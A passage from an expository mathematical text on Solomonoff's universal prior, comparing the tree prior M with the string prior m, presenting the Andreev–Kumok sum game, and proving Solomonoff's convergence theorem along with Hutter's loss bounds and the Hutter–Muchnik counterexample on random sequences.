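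M(x) ≍ Σ m(i)·νᵢ(x).

Within the tree prior M, the string prior thus distributes probability over the hypotheses, which are separate entries in a list, while M itself distributes probability over the data, where the probability of a string includes that of its continuations. The fair coin can have a positive weight as a hypothesis even though it gives probability zero to each infinite sequence.

M does not determine the weights uniquely. If ν is an equal mixture of ν₀ and ν₁, then giving weight 1/3 to each of the three produces the same function as giving weight 1/2 to each of ν₀ and ν₁. The two weightings give identical forecasts for all data, although they assign different probabilities to the hypotheses. The full list always allows such changes because it contains universal semimeasures, which are mixtures of everything else in the list.

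### Domination and the three definitions

The third definition admits every lower semicomputable continuous semimeasure that dominates all the others, without referring to machines or lists. M and ξ both qualify because each is a mixture that gives every lower semicomputable continuous semimeasure a positive weight.

Domination at the nodes extends to sets of infinite sequences, so a set with positive probability under some computable measure also has positive probability under M. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) uses this to justify treating M as an a priori probability. If M gives probability zero to the sequences that lack some property, then a sequence from any source in the class has that property with probability 1, even if we don't know the source.

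Shen and colleagues restate domination in terms of code lengths. The a priori complexity KM = −log M is the smallest function k, up to an additive constant, that a program can approximate from above and that satisfies

Σ 2^(−k(x)) ≤ 1 for every prefix-free set of strings, where the sum runs over the strings x in the set.

For prefix complexity K, the corresponding condition is that the sum of 2^(−k(x)) over all strings x is at most 1. The condition for KM is weaker because it only bounds sums over prefix-free sets, which never contain both a string and its continuation. To prove the statement, we take any such k and let u(x) be the least upper bound of the sums of 2^(−k(y)) over prefix-free sets of extensions y of x, where x counts as an extension of itself. This u is a lower semicomputable continuous semimeasure with u(x) ≥ 2^(−k(x)). Since M dominates u, KM exceeds k by at most a constant.

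Earlier proofs showed only that the three definitions give priors that agree up to constant factors. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter showed that the Solomonoff priors and the universal mixtures form exactly the same class, apart from the value at the root, and that the class of universally dominant semimeasures is strictly larger.

Grouping programs by codeword turns a Solomonoff prior into a mixture. To go the other way, we start with a mixture whose weights wᵢ we can approximate from below. Each time the approximation to wᵢ rises, we split the increase into powers of two and request a codeword of length n for each power 2⁻ⁿ. The requests have a total weight of at most 1, so the allocation method from the coding theorem can satisfy them with prefix-free codewords. We then define U to run Tᵢ on the rest of the input after any codeword for i. Those codewords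 have a total probability of exactly wᵢ, so the output distribution of U is the original mixture.

A dominant semimeasure outside this class is easy to construct from any dominant semimeasure δ. The new function δ′ equals 1 at the root, 1/2 at the nodes 0 and 1, and δ/2 at every deeper node. It is still dominant because it is never less than δ/2. But δ′(0) + δ′(1) = 1, whereas a Solomonoff prior always has M(0) + M(1) < 1, since some inputs make U run without writing anything.

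Wood, Sunehag and Hutter derive this inequality from a lower bound that applies at every node. For each Solomonoff prior there is a constant c > 0 such that

M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1) ≥ c·2^(−K(n))·M(x), where n is the length of x.

The proof uses a fixed program q that reads a self-delimiting description of n, runs U on the remaining input until n bits have appeared, and then stops all output. Placing q and the shortest description of n in front of any program that reaches x gives a program that writes only x. The extra input multiplies the probability by 2^(−|q|−K(n)), which gives the bound with c = 2^(−|q|). A dominant semimeasure need not lose any probability at a particular node. For example, δ′ loses none at the root.

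This difference may not matter for prediction. The standard convergence proofs need only domination, and Wood, Sunehag and Hutter leave open whether the additional property of Solomonoff priors helps induction.

### A run of zeros on the tree

On the small machine, P_T(0ⁿ) is 1/2 + 2^(−n−2) for n ≥ 2, and it falls towards 1/2. M behaves in the same way. Some finite program makes U write zeros for ever. If its length is c bits, it contributes to every run of zeros, so

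M(0ⁿ) ≥ 2^(−c) for every n.

If c were 20, the probability of a thousand zeros would be at least about one in a million, and so would the probability of 2^1000 zeros. A longer run cannot be more probable than a shorter one, so the values M(0ⁿ) decrease to a positive limit L, which is the probability that U writes zeros forever. But m(0ⁿ) tends to zero.

As the run of 0s grows, the predicted probability of another 0, M(0ⁿ⁺¹)/M(0ⁿ), tends to L/L = 1. The predicted probability of a 1 tends to zero, since M(0ⁿ1) is at most M(0ⁿ) − M(0ⁿ⁺¹), which tends to zero.

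The same argument applies to the digits of π or any other computable sequence, because one finite program writes the whole sequence. Shen and colleagues also prove the converse: if M stays above some positive ε along a sequence, then the sequence is computable. The proof uses the set B of all strings x with M(x) > ε. A program can list B, because for each x in B it will eventually find a lower bound for M(x) that exceeds ε. Any prefix-free subset of B has fewer than 1/ε members, because the values of M on such a set add up to at most 1.

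We take a prefix-free subset of B with as many members as possible. The sequence must pass through one of its members, since otherwise we could add a long prefix of the sequence to the subset. B cannot branch beyond that member, since otherwise we could replace the member by two strings on different branches. To compute the sequence, we list B and wait for ever longer extensions of that member to appear. They all lie on a single path, so they give us the bits in order.

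At the other extreme is a path that always moves to the child with the smaller value of M. That child has at most half its parent's value, so M is at most 2^(−n) at depth n on this path. M is also at least a constant times 2^(−n) at every node at depth n, because it dominates the fair coin measure.

M depends on the order of the bits in a string. The string 1 followed by n zeros has a probability bounded away from zero, since one program writes a 1 and then zeros forever. The reversed string is n zeros followed by a 1. No string of this form is a prefix of another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and therefore tend to zero as n grows. Reversing a string changes its prefix complexity K by at most a constant, but it can change KM by an arbitrarily large amount. Shen and colleagues conclude that we cannot speak of the a priori complexity of a pair or a graph without saying how we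 encode it as a string.

### Finite and infinite outputs together

The values of M describe a probability distribution over all possible outputs of U, finite and infinite. Levin's 1971 thesis, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), already combines finite and infinite sequences in one space.

Any continuous semimeasure a with a(root) = 1 corresponds to exactly one distribution on this space. The probability that the output is exactly the finite string x is the defect at x. The probability that the output is infinite and begins with x is the limit, as n grows, of the sum of a over all extensions of x at depth n. The sum excludes outputs that end before depth n, so only infinite outputs count in the limit.

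On the small machine, the total below node 0 is 7/8 at depths 1 and 2. At depth 3 it falls to 5/8, because the output 01 has ended, and it stays there at every greater depth. So the probability of an infinite output that begins with 0 is 5/8. Over the whole tree, infinite outputs have a total probability of 3/4, and the only finite output, 01, has the remaining 1/4.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a semimeasure with the value 1 at the root is a measure exactly when the output is infinite with probability 1. M is not a measure, because its defect is positive at every node. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes between interpreting this defect as a real chance that the sequence ends and interpreting it as merely a flaw in the predictor.

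M gives positive probability to every finite string as a complete output and to every computable infinite sequence. Shen and colleagues prove the converse, that each noncomputable sequence has probability zero. Together, however, the noncomputable sequences have positive probability, because the fair coin has positive weight in the mixture and produces a noncomputable sequence with probability 1, since there are only countably many computable ones.

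## How much the two priors differ on the same string

The string prior never exceeds the tree prior by more than a constant factor, and it falls below the tree prior by at most the cost of specifying the string's length. For every string x of length n,

KM(x) − c ≤ K(x) ≤ KM(x) + K(n) + c,

where the constant c does not depend on x. By the coding theorem, this means that m(x) is at most a constant times M(x) and at least a constant times 2^(−K(n))·M(x). For n = 1,000,000, the upper bound log n + 2 log log n on K(n) comes to about 29 bits, plus a constant. So on a string of a million bits, K and KM differ by at most about 29 bits plus a constant.

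### Proof of the two bounds

To compare m with M, we first turn m into a function on the tree. The extension sum of x adds up the string prior of x and all its extensions:

Mc(x) = Σ m(xy), where the sum runs over all strings y, including the empty one.

At the root this is the total of m, which is at most 1. At any other node, Mc(x) = m(x) + Mc(x0) + Mc(x1), so Mc(x) is at least the total of its two children. Mc is therefore a lower semicomputable continuous semimeasure, and M dominates it. Hence

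m(x) ≤ Mc(x) ≤ c·M(x).

Hölzl and Porter (2015), in *Randomness for computable measures and initial segment complexity*, prove a more general inequality:

KM(xy) ≤ K(x) + KM(y) + a constant.

Their proof amounts to building a monotone machine that reads a self-delimiting program for x, prints x, and then runs the universal monotone machine on the rest of the input. If the input bits are coin tosses, they begin with the shortest program for x with probability 2^(−K(x)), and the remaining tosses produce an output beginning with y with probability M(y). If y is empty, the inequality reduces to the bound we just proved. Only x needs a self-delimiting program, because the machine has to detect where that program ends before it can start on y.

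For the other bound, we cannot simply add up M over all strings, since the total is infinite. But the nodes at depth n exclude one another, so the values of M at that depth add up to at most 1. We give depth n the weight m(n) and consider the function m(n)·M(x), where n is the length of x. Its total over all strings is

Σ m(n)·(sum of M(x) over strings x of length n) ≤ Σ m(n) ≤ 1.

This function is a lower semicomputable discrete semimeasure, so m dominates it:

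m(x) ≥ c·m(n)·M(x), for another constant c > 0.

Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, takes a route that shows where the extra bits come from. If we fix n and tell the machine what it is, M restricted to the strings of length n is a discrete semimeasure, and the conditional form of the coding theorem gives

K(x|n) ≤ KM(x) + a constant.

If the length n of x is known, "the output begins with x" and "the output is x" are the same event. If it isn't, a program that prints exactly x must also determine where the string stops. K(n) extra bits are always enough for this, because the program can begin with a shortest description of n.

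Specifying where a string ends takes few bits at some lengths and many at others. Hölzl and Porter use this to show that K and KM define the same class of "complex" sequences, those whose prefixes have complexity above some computable function that grows without bound. Suppose that the first h(k) bits of a sequence have prefix complexity at least k for every k, where h is computable. We can describe the length h(k) by describing k, which takes at most 2 log k bits plus a constant. So at these lengths KM is at least k − 2 log k minus a constant, which also grows without bound.

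### Three kinds of string

The gap can be as large as K(n), and it can also vanish.

| String | M(x), up to a constant factor | m(x), up to a constant factor | K(x) − KM(x), up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| n zeros, 0ⁿ | 1 | 2^(−K(n)) | K(n) |
| n zeros and then a 1, 0ⁿ1 | 2^(−K(n)) | 2^(−K(n)) | 0 |
| most strings of length n | 2^(−n) | 2^(−n−K(n)) | K(n) |

The row for 0ⁿ combines the earlier results on runs of zeros.

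For 0ⁿ1, recall that no string of this form is a prefix of another, so the values M(0ⁿ1) add up to at most 1. As a function of n, M(0ⁿ1) is therefore a lower semicomputable discrete semimeasure, which gives

M(0ⁿ1) ≤ c·m(n).

In the other direction, M(0ⁿ1) is at least a constant times m(0ⁿ1), and m(0ⁿ1) ≍ m(n) because a program can convert n into 0ⁿ1 and back. So all three quantities agree up to constant factors. M and m agree on this string because the final 1 already marks where it ends, so a program for the complete string needs no extra information about where to stop. Adding the 1 to a run of n zeros reduces M by a factor of about 2^(K(n)) but changes m by at most a constant factor, which is why the two priors give different answers to the puzzle of the thousand zeros.

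The argument works for any prefix-free set whose members a program can list. On such a set, M is a discrete semimeasure, so m and M agree up to a constant factor that depends on the set. For example, we can encode a string by writing each bit twice and adding 01 at the end, so that 10 becomes 110001. No codeword is a prefix of another, so the tree prior M gives the codeword for x the same probability as the string prior m gives x, up to a constant factor.

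In the last row, the value of m follows from the earlier result that K(x) is n + K(n), up to a constant, for most strings of length n. M(x) is never below a constant times 2^(−n). Since the values of M at depth n add up to at most 1, fewer than one string in a thousand has M(x) above 1,000·2^(−n).

The gap between K and KM is the same in the rows for 0ⁿ and for most strings, but its relative size differs greatly. On a typical string of a million bits, KM is about a million, and K exceeds it by up to about 29 bits, plus a constant. On a million zeros, KM is a constant, so essentially everything in K that grows with n comes from describing the length. It is fair to call K and KM close only in the first case.

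### The ratio along one path

Prediction follows one sequence through its successive prefixes, so it also matters how m(x)/M(x) changes along that sequence. For a string of n zeros, the ratio is about 2^(−K(n)). It tends to zero as n grows, though it jumps up whenever n has a short description. Along any computable sequence, including the sequence of zeros, the ratios have a finite sum, because M stays above a positive constant and the values of m have a finite sum.

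On a path produced by chance, the sum is finite with probability 1. To see this, we let coin tosses supply the input of the universal monotone machine and add up m(x)/M(x) over all prefixes x of its output. The output passes through the node x with probability M(x), and x then contributes m(x)/M(x) to the sum. Its expected contribution is m(x), so the expected value of the whole sum is

Σ M(x)·m(x)/M(x) = Σ m(x) ≤ 1.

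An infinite sum therefore has probability zero under M. By domination, it also has probability zero under every computable measure.

The ratio still fluctuates on such paths. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin exactly when M exceeds 2^(−n) by at most a constant factor on its prefixes of length n. Along such a sequence, KM is therefore n and the gap is K(x) − n, both up to a constant. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) gives a simple proof of Joseph Miller's theorem that this gap comes within a constant of its maximum, K(n), infinitely often exactly when the sequence is 2-random. A 2-random sequence is random even against tests that can use an oracle for the halting problem, and a fair coin produces one with probability 1. But no sequence keeps the gap within a constant of K(n) at every prefix, so even on a 2-random path the gap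 is much smaller than K(n) at some lengths.

Can the ratio stay away from zero on some unusual path? The strings 0ⁿ1 do not provide one, since a path can pass through only one of them. We might try a sequence of long runs of zeros separated by single 1s. A prefix that ends in its k-th 1 is easy to stop at, because a program can count the 1s instead of the bits. Strings that end in their k-th 1 form a prefix-free set for each k, and the proof with depths works again with k in place of n:

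K(x) ≤ KM(x) + K(k) + a constant.

If the runs of zeros are extremely long, K(k) can be far smaller than K(n). But K(k) still tends to infinity as k grows, so this bound allows the ratio to tend to zero, only more slowly.

According to Andreev and Kumok, an unpublished note of 2010 by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proves that the ratio tends to zero on every sequence. So K(x) − KM(x) tends to infinity along every sequence, although it stays bounded on some infinite sets of strings, such as the strings 0ⁿ1.

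Miller then asked whether the ratios m(x)/M(x) over the prefixes of a sequence always have a finite sum. The question comes from the theory of randomness. For a computable measure P, a sequence is random exactly when the sum of m(x)/P(x) over its prefixes is finite, a criterion that goes back to Gács. Replacing the sum with the supremum of the ratios gives the same random sequences. One could try to extend either criterion to semimeasures by replacing P with M. Since M represents having no information about the source, we would like every sequence to count as random for M. Every sequence does under the supremum criterion, because m(x)/M(x) is bounded. Andreev and Kumok proved that the ratios add up to infinity on some sequence, so not every sequence is random for M under the sum criterion.

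### The game behind the infinite sum

Their proof uses a two-player game on the binary tree. The Mathematician places weights w(x) on the nodes, with a total of at most 1. The Adversary directs a flow a(x) through the tree, with 1 at the root and a(x) ≥ a(x0) + a(x1) at every node. Each player sees the other's moves and may raise finitely many values at a time, but may never lower one. The Mathematician wins if the sum of w(x)/a(x) along some path is infinite for the limiting values of w and a.

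If the Mathematician has a computable winning strategy, the theorem follows. We let the Adversary ignore the Mathematician's moves and approximate M from below. A program can then play both sides, so the Mathematician's limiting weights w form a lower semicomputable discrete semimeasure, and m is at least a positive constant times w. Since the strategy wins against any Adversary, the sum of w(x)/M(x) along some path is infinite, and so is the sum of m(x)/M(x) along that path.

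The Mathematician needs to move in stages, because if the weights are fixed in advance, the Adversary can divide the flow at each node in proportion to the total weights in the two subtrees, and then no path has a sum above 1. Suppose the weights are 1/4 on node 0, 1/4 on node 00 and 1/2 on node 1. The Adversary sends 1/2 to node 0, passes all of it on to node 00, and sends 1/2 to node 1. The sum is then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 at node 00 and 1 at node 1.

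The Mathematician can get a sum above 1 by holding back half of the weight. The Mathematician first puts 1/4 on node 0 and 1/4 on node 00. The Adversary then has three options.

- Send less than 1/2 to node 0. Then node 00 also receives less than 1/2, each of the two ratios is above 1/2, and their sum is above 1. The Mathematician can simply wait until the Adversary sends more.
- Send more than 1/2 to node 0. Less than 1/2 is then left for node 1, and the Adversary can never take any flow back. The Mathematician puts the remaining weight of 1/2 on node 1, where the ratio is above 1.
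- Send exactly 1/2 to node 0. To keep the sum at node 00 down to 1, the Adversary has to pass the whole 1/2 on to node 00. The Mathematician then puts the remaining 1/2 on node 01. At most 1/2 of the flow can ever reach node 01, so the ratio there is at least 1. Node 0 adds at least 1/4, since its flow cannot exceed 1, and the sum is at least 5/4.

Andreev and Kumok mention that a more careful version of this strategy guarantees 17/16. To get arbitrarily large sums, they show how to turn a strategy that guarantees a sum of k into one that guarantees k + ε, for some small ε > 0.

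With k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the Mathematician puts 0.1 on node 0 and keeps 0.9 in reserve. If the Adversary immediately sends 2/11 or more of the flow to node 0, at most 9/11 is left for node 1, and putting the whole reserve there gives a ratio of at least 1.1. To avoid this, the Adversary must keep the flow to node 0 below 2/11, and the weight of 0.1 on node 0 then contributes more than 0.55 to every path through it.

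Meanwhile, the Mathematician divides the reserve into n equal parts and places them one at a time on n nodes above node 0, none of which is a prefix of another. At first, a part needs a ratio of only about 0.55 to bring the sum on its path up to 1.1, and the Adversary can prevent this only by sending about 1.64/n of the flow to that node. As the reserve shrinks, the threat at node 1 weakens and the Adversary can safely send more flow to node 0, so blocking each of the last parts takes only about 0.9/n. For large n, blocking every part would take a total flow of about 1.03, but only 1 is available. The Adversary therefore fails to block some part, and the Mathematician gets a sum of at least 1.1.

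For larger k, the Mathematician does not place each part on a single node but uses it to play the strategy for k in the subtree above that node. The same applies to the reserve at node 1. The flow that the Adversary needs to block every attempt approaches

(k(1 − ε) + ε·ln(1/ε)) / (k + ε)

as n grows, where ln is the natural logarithm. This exceeds 1 whenever ln(1/ε) > k + 1, so a small enough ε always works. The gains shrink quickly, since ε has to be below e^(−k−1), and reaching a sum of 10 in this way takes tens of thousands of rounds. But near any finite value of k the gains stay above a positive bound, so repeated improvement takes k past every limit.

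A strategy that guarantees a sum of k with a total weight of 1 can be scaled down to guarantee a sum of 1 with a total weight of 1/k. The Mathematician can therefore play infinitely many finite games, with weight limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One game occupies a finite subtree at the root, further games occupy subtrees above each of its leaves, and so on up the tree. In every subtree some path has a sum of at least 1, even if the Adversary sends the subtree much less than the full flow. Joining these paths end to end gives an infinite path with an infinite sum.

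The path need not be very complicated to define. By adding some precautions to the strategy, Andreev and Kumok obtain a path whose 1s mark the members of a set that a program can list. The program can confirm that a bit is 1, but there may be no way to confirm that a bit is 0.

The sum can be infinite only because the Adversary cannot withdraw flow, a restriction that corresponds to approximating M from below. With an oracle for the halting problem, we could compute the extension sums of m to any accuracy and divide the flow in proportion to them, as the Adversary does against fixed weights. For the resulting measure a′, the sum of m(x)/a′(x) is at most 1 on every path. If we redefine the tree prior to include semimeasures approximable with this oracle, it dominates a′, and the sums stay below the same constant on all sequences.

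Andreev and Kumok leave open which sequences have a finite sum with the ordinary M. They ask whether these sequences are related to the K-trivial sequences, whose prefixes have the same prefix complexity as their lengths, up to a constant. Every computable sequence is K-trivial, and so are some noncomputable ones.

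## Why the tree prior learns to predict

Domination compares the values of M and of a source on whole strings, whereas a forecast is the ratio of a child's value to its parent's. In 1978, Solomonoff proved that domination is enough to make the forecasts converge as well. Suppose that a computable measure μ generates the bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for μ. At a node x, the squared error of M is

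e(x) = Σ (M(b | x) − μ(b | x))², where the sum runs over the two bits b = 0 and b = 1.

The sequence passes through x with probability μ(x), so the expected squared error over all time is the sum of μ(x)·e(x) over the whole tree. Solomonoff's convergence theorem states that

Σ μ(x)·e(x) ≤ K(μ)·ln 2 + a constant,

where the constant depends on the universal machine but not on μ. Since the expected total is finite, the total is finite with probability 1, and the error e(x) then tends to zero along the sequence.

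### Sources without randomness

The proof is shortest for a source that always emits the same computable sequence. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be the probabilities that M gives to the correct bit at each step, and suppose that a program of k bits writes the whole sequence. As we saw with runs of zeros, M then never falls below 2^(−k) along the path. By the chain rule, the product p₁·p₂·…·pₙ is the value of M on the first n bits. Taking logarithms gives

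−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ = −ln M(first n bits) ≤ k·ln 2.

Since 1 − p is never greater than −ln p, the total shortfall from certainty satisfies

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + … ≤ k·ln 2.

For a 100-bit program, the total shortfall is at most 69.3, however long the sequence runs, so M can give the correct bit a probability below 0.99 at most about 6,900 times.

Now suppose we always guess the bit to which M gives the higher probability. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so whenever we guess wrong, the correct bit had a probability of at most 1/2, and the value of M on the path falls by at least half. It starts at 1 and never drops below 2^(−100), so we guess wrong at most 100 times.

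M also predicts far ahead. Its values along the path decrease to a positive limit, so the probability that all the remaining bits match the program's output tends to 1 as more bits are seen.

### The proof for random sources

For a random source, M cannot approach certainty, so we compare its forecasts with the true probabilities. The proof measures the difference by relative entropy, which at a node x is

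d(x) = Σ μ(b | x)·ln(μ(b | x)/M(b | x)), summed over the two bits b.

The quantity d(x) is the average, under μ, of the logarithm of the true probability minus the logarithm of the forecast. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.4, d(x) is about 0.0204 and the squared error e(x) is 0.02.

**Domination** bounds the total relative entropy. Since μ is computable, there is a constant c > 0, the same for every μ, such that M(x) ≥ c·2^(−K(μ))·μ(x) for every string x. Hence

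ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ)·ln 2 + ln(1/c).

The bound holds for every string that μ can produce, so it also holds for the average over all strings of length n, weighted by μ. We call this average Dₙ.

**The chain rule** divides Dₙ among the individual forecasts. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of the conditional probabilities along the path to x, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term for each bit. (If M is less than 1 at the root, there is one further term, which is positive, and we can drop it.) Averaging over the strings of length n gives

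Σ μ(x)·d(x) ≤ Dₙ, where the sum runs over all strings shorter than n.

The semimeasure inequality implies e(x) ≤ d(x), which lets us replace relative entropy by squared error. Let z be the forecast with the larger error and y the true probability of the same bit. The two forecasts add up to at most 1 and the true probabilities add up to exactly 1, so the larger error is a shortfall, meaning z ≤ y. (If the errors are equal in size, we choose one that is a shortfall.) Therefore e(x) ≤ 2(y − z)².

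The forecast for the other bit is at most 1 − z. Raising it to 1 − z can only reduce the relative entropy, so

d(x) ≥ y·ln(y/z) + (1 − y)·ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

It remains to show that the right-hand side is at least 2(y − z)². The two are equal when z = y. The derivative of their difference with respect to z is

(z − y)·(1/(z(1 − z)) − 4).

The second factor is never negative, because z(1 − z) is at most 1/4. The difference therefore does not decrease as z moves away from y in either direction, and it is never negative.

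Together, the three parts imply that the sum of μ(x)·e(x) over all strings shorter than n is at most K(μ)·ln 2 + ln(1/c). This bound does not depend on n, so it also holds for the sum over the whole tree.

This last part of the proof fails if the forecasts can add up to more than 1, as the ratios of the string prior can. For example, if both forecasts for a fair coin were 1, the relative entropy would be ln(1/2), or about −0.69, while the squared error would be 0.5. A negative relative entropy at one node could offset large errors at other nodes.

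Solomonoff's original theorem counts the squared error for only one of the two bits, and its bound is half as large. The proof above gives this version too, since d(x) is at least twice the square of the larger error.

### How large the errors can be

For a source with a description of 100 bits, the expected squared errors add up to at most 69.3 plus a constant. Leaving the constant aside, M is wrong by 0.1 or more about the probability of the next bit at most 3,500 times on average. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is 350,000, because making the error ten times smaller makes the limit a hundred times larger. Over the first million bits, the root-mean-square error in the probability of a 1 is at most about 0.006.

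Could the total be much larger than its expected value on an unlucky run? Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that this is very unlikely. They measure the error at a node by the Hellinger distance,

h(x) = Σ (√M(b | x) − √μ(b | x))², summed over the two bits b.

The Hellinger distance is also at most d(x), so its expected total satisfies the same bound. The probability that the total along the sequence exceeds this bound by r or more is at most e^(−r/2). For the 100-bit source, the probability that the total exceeds the bound by 20 or more is less than one in 22,000.

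The bound on the Hellinger distance also implies that, with probability 1, the ratio M(b | x)/μ(b | x) tends to 1 for the bits b that occur. For the other bit, the ratio need not converge. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source whose n-th bit is a 1 with probability 1/(2n³). With probability 0.45, this source emits only zeros. After n zeros, M assigns a probability of at least c/n² to a 1, for some positive constant c, so it overestimates the true probability by a factor that grows at least linearly in n. The difference between the two probabilities still tends to zero.

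The theorem assumes that μ is computable, but domination also gives a guarantee when it is not. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) compares M with an arbitrary computable mixture ξ. Since M dominates ξ, for any source μ the total relative entropy of M exceeds that of ξ by at most K(ξ)·ln 2 plus a constant.

M learns a coin's bias even if the bias is a noncomputable number. The relative entropy of Laplace's mixture after n tosses is about half of ln n, or roughly 7 after a million tosses. Laplace's mixture has a short program, so M's relative entropy is larger by at most a constant. If the bias is computable, the relative entropy usually still grows this way for Laplace's mixture but stays bounded for M.

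### When the errors occur

The theorem limits the total error without determining when the errors occur, so, as Hutter notes, it gives no guarantee for the next bit after a given number of observations. It does not even imply that the expected error at step t falls faster than 1/t, although Li and Vitányi claim this in a standard textbook. In Hutter's counterexample to the inference, the error is 1/√t when t is a perfect cube and zero otherwise. These errors have a finite sum, but at t = 1,000,000 the error is one in a thousand, a thousand times larger than 1/t.

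Forecasts after a run of zeros show a similar pattern. We found earlier that M(0ⁿ1) ≍ 2^(−K(n)), and M(0ⁿ) stays above a positive constant, so

M(1 | 0ⁿ) ≍ 2^(−K(n)).

This probability has the same peaks as m(0ⁿ), at powers of two and other numbers with short descriptions. If the zeros stand for sunrises, M assigns a much higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a day in the same century whose number has no short description.

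Hutter accepts that this looks odd but does not think it completely absurd. He points out that people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, and that some natural processes follow the powers of two. The deterministic bound also prevents the peaks from being too high too often, because the probabilities that M gives to a 1 after n zeros have a finite sum over all n. And if we don't know how many sunrises there have been, we have to average over the possible numbers, which smooths out the peaks.

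Hutter also derives bounds for a single step on an arbitrary sequence. The probability that M assigns to the wrong bit at step n is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), so it is never zero. If a program of k bits writes the first n bits of the sequence, this probability is at most a constant times 2^(2k−K(n)). For k = 100, this upper bound is uninformative until K(n) exceeds 200, which requires n to be above about 2^185, whereas the bound on the total is useful much sooner.

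The bound on the total can also be far too pessimistic once some data are available. Hutter's example, with images as the symbols instead of bits, is a source that repeats one image whose shortest description has a million bits. The theorem allows hundreds of thousands of errors, but anyone who has seen the image a couple of times expects to see it again. He cites a bound for the errors that remain after the first n symbols x:

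expected future error ≤ (K(μ | x) + K(n))·ln 2 + a constant.

Here K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ given x. Once the first image is known, a short program can describe the source by repeating that image, so the expected future error is at most a constant.

### From forecasts to decisions

Errors in a forecast matter only if they lead to worse decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.2 and getting wet has a loss of 1. We should carry the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 0.2. If the true probability is 0.15, a forecast of 0.19 does no harm, because we still leave the umbrella at home. With a forecast of 0.25, we carry it and lose 0.2, when we would lose only 0.15 on average by leaving it.

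Hutter's loss bound covers any decision problem in which each choice has a loss between 0 and 1, depending on the next bit. At every step, one decision-maker minimises the expected loss according to M and another minimises it according to the true source μ. Let L_M and L_μ be their expected total losses over the first n bits. Then

√L_M ≤ √L_μ + √(2·K(μ)·ln 2 + a constant).

No method of choosing has a smaller expected loss than L_μ, because μ gives the true probabilities. If we ignore the constant, the last term is about 11.8 for the 100-bit source, which gives the following limits.

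| Loss with the true source known, L_μ | Upper bound on L_M | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | |
| 10,000 | 12,500 | 25 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 1,023,700 | 2.4 per cent |

The extra loss may grow without limit, but only in proportion to the square root of L_μ, so the ratio of the two losses tends to 1 if L_μ tends to infinity.

The proof starts from a single decision. Suppose that M recommends the choice s and that r is the best choice under μ. Write μ(s) and M(s) for the expected losses of s under the true probabilities and under the forecasts, and similarly for r. Since M recommends s, M(s) ≤ M(r), and therefore

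√μ(s) − √μ(r) ≤ (√μ(s) − √M(s)) + (√M(r) − √μ(r)).

Each bracket is the difference between the square roots of one choice's expected losses under two distributions. By the triangle inequality, and because no loss exceeds 1, each bracket is at most √h(x). So the left-hand side is at most 2√h(x), and its square is at most 4h(x).

Hutter improves this to 2h(x) by comparing only the losses in which s and r differ. For each possible outcome, he subtracts the smaller of the two losses from both. He then sums over all steps and uses another triangle inequality to bound (√L_M − √L_μ)² by twice the total expected Hellinger distance, which gives the result.

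### Convergence on individual sequences

The theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1, which permits exceptions that together have probability zero under μ. Some exceptions are unavoidable. For example, a fair coin could produce an endless run of zeros, on which M's forecasts for another zero tend to 1 while the true probability remains 1/2. But endless zeros do not look like the output of a fair coin, and we could hope that M converges on every sequence that does.

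Martin-Löf randomness makes this idea precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure μ if there is a constant C such that

M(x) ≤ C·μ(x) for every prefix x of the sequence.

This characterisation is due to Levin and extends the one given earlier for the fair coin. A random sequence passes every effective statistical test, such as the law of large numbers, and a sequence drawn from μ is random with probability 1.

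By domination, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) also stays above a positive constant, so on a random sequence it remains between two positive bounds. If the ratio converged to a positive limit, the forecasts for the bits that occur would converge too. But the ratio could keep moving between 1 and 2, and then the forecasts would remain wrong. According to Hutter, a published proof that M converges on all random sequences assumed without proof that the ratio has a limit. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*, asked whether the textbook result was true.

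Hutter and Muchnik showed that it is false for some universal M. They start with any universal M that is at most 1 at the root and define a sequence α one bit at a time. At depth n, α moves to child 0 if M is at most 2^(−n) there, and to child 1 otherwise. In the second case, M is below 2^(−n) at child 1, because the parent has at most 2·2^(−n) and child 0 has more than half of that. So M is at most 2^(−n) at every depth n along α, which makes α random for the fair coin.

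Imagine the tree drawn with 0 on the left and 1 on the right. If we compute α from approximations to M that increase over time, the approximate sequence can only move to the right. We can therefore approximate from below the function

ν(x) = the probability that a fair coin produces a sequence that passes through x and lies to the left of α.

Suppose that x is a prefix of α and that the next two bits of α are 0 and 1. Every sequence that starts with x1 lies to the right of α, so ν(x1) = 0 and ν(x0) = ν(x). Every sequence that starts with x00 lies to the left of α, so ν(x) is at least the fair-coin probability of x00. M(x) is at most the fair-coin probability of x, which is four times that of x00, so M(x) ≤ 4ν(x).

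Now let

M′ = (8/9)·ν + (1/9)·M.

M′ is lower semicomputable and dominates M, so it is also universal. At x, its forecast for a 0 is at least

(8/9)·ν(x) / ((8/9)·ν(x) + (4/9)·ν(x)) = 2/3,

although the true probability is 1/2. The pair 01 begins at about a quarter of all positions in a random sequence, so the forecasts of M′ on α do not converge to 1/2.

At these positions M′ gives the bit that occurs a higher probability than the fair coin does. Lower probabilities at other positions must offset this, because M′(x) can exceed the fair-coin probability of x by at most a constant factor along α. The failure does not contradict the convergence theorem, because a fair coin produces α with probability zero.

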